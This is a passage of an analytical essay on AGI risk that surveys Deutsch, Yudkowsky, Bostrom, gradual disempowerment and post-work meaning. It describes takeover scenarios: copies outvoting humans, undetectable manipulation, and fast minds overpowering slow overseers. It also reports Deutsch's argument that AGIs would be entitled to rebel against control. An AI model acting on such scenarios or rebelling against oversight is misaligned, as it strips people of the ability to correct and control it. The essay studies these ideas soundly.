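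He compares creating an AGI to raising a child. A programmer who built an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would wrong it as much as parents would wrong a child by leaving them unable to choose a path in life. He thinks the AGI would be morally entitled to rebel, and that some AGIs eventually would, as human slaves have. On this view, trying to control AGIs through rewards and punishments is itself dangerous.

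An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, recommends a similar policy for more cautious reasons. It presents letting AIs own their labour as a safeguard against those that might otherwise deceive people. If the AIs were friendly, little would be lost, because they could give their income away. Unlike Deutsch, the essay recommends combining rights with efforts to keep AIs under control.

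Full rights for AGIs would be hard to reconcile with their ability to copy themselves. Deutsch points out that an AGI has to share its possessions with each copy, but with full rights, every copy would get its own vote. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 US presidential election. An AGI that could afford 160 million copies could outvote all of them without breaking any law. A country could deny copies the vote, but then some AGIs would not have full rights.

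### Can a mind with one goal be creative?

Bostrom's best-known example of a dangerous machine is one whose only goal is to make paper clips, so it turns the whole planet into them. Deutsch thinks such a machine would be bad at achieving that goal. He argues that the more a person's creativity is forced into "a monomaniacal channel", the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

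A chess engine can safely ignore most lines of play because its rules and its goal never change. Someone facing a new kind of problem can't know in advance which ideas to ignore. They may even have to change their goal, so a mind that can't question its goal can't consider some of the ideas it might need.

Deutsch's evidence comes from prehistory. He believes that people could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures trained children to dread anything new. When creativity went wrong in this way, societies stagnated rather than transforming the planet.

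But on Deutsch's own account, those cultures suppressed new methods as well as new goals, and a fixed goal doesn't require suppressing new methods. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would have good reason to study chemistry, mining law and human psychology, since any of them might help it get more metal. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years before he announced a proof, and he needed many new ideas to get there. Deutsch could answer that Wiles chose his goal and could have dropped it. That freedom matters morally, but it's unclear why it would make someone better at mathematics.

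Even if a fixed goal impairs creativity, Deutsch doesn't say by how much. A machine half as inventive as a free mind but a thousand times faster would still overcome most difficulties first. His argument also doesn't apply to an AGI that freely chose a terrible goal.

### Could ordinary thoughts be enough?

In every war so far, both sides have been universal explainers by Deutsch's definition. The Europeans who conquered the Americas had steel, guns, horses and ships, and they carried diseases that killed far more people than their weapons did. The people living there could have learned everything the Europeans knew, including how to make guns, but they didn't have enough time.

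DragonGod, who defended a view like Deutsch's on LessWrong, accepted that an AI might need only a reasonable time to solve problems that would take human scientists centuries. DragonGod still expected superintelligence to be much less powerful than most people on the forum did, because humans would eventually solve the same problems. One commenter replied that if an AI became powerful enough to destroy us, it wouldn't matter whether its advantage was qualitative or quantitative. Another said it was fair to ask whether an AGI could have a thought that no human would understand in a billion years, but that the answer had no practical importance for risk. A third imagined a medieval lord facing someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord could learn the recipe in an afternoon, but that wouldn't help him if his walls had already come down.

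Large numbers can have the same effect as gunpowder. A million copies of a capable engineer, each working ten times as fast as a person and never resting, would do the work of 42 million full-time engineers, since a week has 168 hours and a normal working week has 40. That is nearly the number of people employed in Germany. If the copies shared a goal that conflicted with ours, they could earn money, design weapons, break into computers and hire people to do what they couldn't do themselves. People already do all of these things, so none of them would require thinking that we couldn't follow.

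Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, argued that speed can make a mind dangerous in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). People discover that their universe is a simulation run by much slower beings, and they have half a billion years to think while three days pass outside. They work out the physics of the outside world from a few images and take over that world before the beings suspect anything.

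The story makes speed look more decisive than it would probably be. The people in it think about 60 billion times as fast as their overseers. Aaronson's Einstein, sped up a thousandfold, would fit only about eight years of thinking into three days. The people in the story also learn a great deal from very little data, whereas real machines might have to wait for experiments. But real machines would have much longer than three days.

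Yudkowsky thinks a machine could have advantages beyond speed and numbers. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he compares a superintelligence's plans to a design for an air conditioner sent back to the thirteenth century. Engineers could study the design and still not see why cold air would come out, because the design relies on physics they didn't know. He thinks we understand our own minds about as poorly as they understood physics, so a machine could manipulate people in ways they wouldn't recognise even if they read every word it wrote.

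Deutsch could accept this example, since a thirteenth-century engineer could learn the physics in a year or two. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) comes closer to claiming a difference in kind. It attributes most of the gap between people and chimpanzees to better mental algorithms rather than larger brains. If evolution produced one such improvement, engineers might find another.

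A difference in kind would matter for defence because no amount of checking would be enough for some plans. If machines differ from us only in degree, people can check a dangerous plan before anyone carries it out, given enough time and help. But they may not have enough time. Mathematicians needed two weeks and a lot of AI help to get a reasonable grasp of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so people would have almost no chance of understanding a plan of the same length in time if a machine carried it out overnight.

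So machines can endanger people even if they think only in the ways people do. To show that they would, someone would have to give reasons to expect that the machines' goals would conflict with ours and that people couldn't defend themselves with machines of their own. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that writers on the subject have mostly tried to show that AIs might seize vast amounts of power, and have paid much less attention to whether people would lose theirs as a result.

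Deutsch would have to show that people will get their upgrades before the machines' lead becomes decisive, or that almost every AGI brought up in an open society will turn out decent. The slow progress of brain implants makes early upgrades the weakest part of his case. Most people do turn out decent, but rare failures of upbringing would be more dangerous among AGIs because, unlike a human criminal, an AGI could make many copies of itself.

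### Losing influence without a revolt

People could also lose control even if no machine ever wanted to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the US economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

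If a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike by half the country's workers would cost it 30% of its income for as long as the strike lasted, so it has to listen to them. If machines did nearly all the work and wage taxes supplied only 2% of revenue, the same strike would cost it 1%. Governments funded largely by oil already depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less answerable to them.

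Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them loyal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would remove this limit, and that better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they began.

Culture has a similar limit. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it usually disappeared with them. If machines could produce and spread ideas by themselves, a harmful ideology would no longer need healthy human followers to survive.

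Nobody has to intend any of this. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a ministry that replaces its clerks with AI saves money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the result as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". It compares AI to the power grid, which nobody could now switch off without immense harm.

Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If wages collapse, a government could tax the profits from the machines and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend for their food on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

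Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because machines can put these to more profitable use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss of influence is permanent only if people also have no realistic way left to regain it. A bad government that voters or rebels could still remove would therefore not be a permanent loss.

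#### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, objects that the end of wages wouldn't leave humanity poor, because by default humans will own the machines. These owners could use AIs to invest their profits, and their spending would still shape what companies and artists produced. Influence might pass from most people to a small group, which Davidson considers a serious risk but a different one from the disempowerment of all humans.

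Davidson also can't see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose power if their AIs were aligned, meaning the AIs reliably did what these leaders wanted. There are only a few dozen of them, and their AIs could warn them what was coming and help them negotiate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Since the change would be gradual, people could also respond once they saw it happening.

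One reply is that people can own the machines on paper without controlling them. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. The machines' owners could end up in the same position. However, English kings lost their power partly through force. Parliament's side defeated and beheaded Charles I, and James II fled when an army landed to replace him. This history fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual one.

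In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* says the main uncertainty is whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If the countries in an arms race all had AGI diplomats, the diplomats might find a treaty that nobody had thought of. Or each might try to win by making a threat it couldn't withdraw, such as programming its country's weapons to fire unless the other side gave way. If two of them did this at once, neither could back down.

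In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection, which is that the theory leaves out resistance. Under the theory, each change reinforces the next, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, perhaps well before it can replace them. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Similarly, people who expect powerful AI could cause a political upheaval even if the AI never arrived. That makes a smooth decline less likely, but the upheaval could be dangerous too.

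Davidson's objections are good, but they offer little comfort to most people, who would lose their influence whether it went to the machines or to a few dozen of the machines' owners.

Davidson's argument also conflicts with Deutsch's remedy. It relies on people owning the machines, while Deutsch wants AGIs to be free and to own property. Suppose AGIs start with 1% of all wealth and increase it by 20% a year, while people's wealth grows by 5% a year. After about 34 years, the AGIs would own half of all wealth. People would be more than five times as rich, and nobody would have cheated or attacked them. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AIs' wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. But if only AGIs had to pay this tax, they wouldn't have equal rights.

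### What would people do if nothing went wrong?

Suppose instead that AGI is safe and provides for everyone. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom treats the loss of jobs as the easier part of the problem, because a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could deal with it.

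It would be harder to live in a world where even private efforts had become pointless. Tiny robots might keep your body fit while you slept, and a machine might put a new language straight into your brain. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that you might be "slightly harming your child" by raising it yourself, because an AI could be a better parent. A child's drawing for its parents is one of the few things a machine couldn't improve on, because they want it for having been drawn by their child.

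Bostrom is still optimistic, because he thinks such lives could contain so much pleasure and beauty that people might not mind having less meaning. Machines could also give people challenges that made full use of human abilities, which he calls artificial purpose. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and nobody's life would do that if machines could do everything better. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories.

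In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) welcomes the end of work because he considers work bad for most people most of the time. He is more worried about automation in the rest of life, because it breaks the link between what people do and what happens. A volunteer who wants to cure a disease gets little satisfaction if a machine would have cured it without her. Danaher fears that people would become passive recipients of benefits and no longer achieve anything.

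People could try to stay useful by merging with machines, much as Deutsch proposes. Danaher doubts that the technology will be ready in time, and thinks that if it worked, it might draw people back into the jobs he wants them to escape. In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), he recommends games instead. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined a game, roughly, as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, use clubs even though they could carry the ball to the hole. Danaher says a game serves no higher purpose, but its players can still develop skills and make friends. He also argues that people do their best craftsmanship without economic pressure. A potter who doesn't have to sell anything, for example, can spend a month on one bowl.

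Mathematicians faced an early version of this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated papers. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal winner, found 16 problems from his own area among them and cried so hard that he woke his daughter. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on one conjecture, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). He compared the release to a company blowing up the site where his team was carefully digging out a dinosaur, then handing them the bones. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, said she was grieving for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem, not for its answer.

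Games can't fully replace what these mathematicians lost. A chess player can always play another game, but nobody can be the first to solve a problem that a machine has already solved, which Terence Tao compared to a spoiler you can't unhear.

Other mathematicians have reasons to continue that don't depend on being first. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, admits that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does. He compares mathematics to chess, which people still study and enjoy although computers have been better at it for decades (Mint). In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed in July were optimistic about their own work. Even those who expected AI to overtake them said this wouldn't change why people might want to do mathematics. A mathematician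 with 45 years' experience writes in Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* that the subject is about understanding why a proof works and extending it to new settings. People still have to do that understanding themselves, even when a machine can explain the proof.

Mint's columnist remembers a school puzzle about making four equilateral triangles from six matchsticks. It seemed impossible until the next day, when the columnist realised on the way to class that the matchsticks could form a pyramid. Plenty of people had solved it before, but that didn't spoil the excitement.
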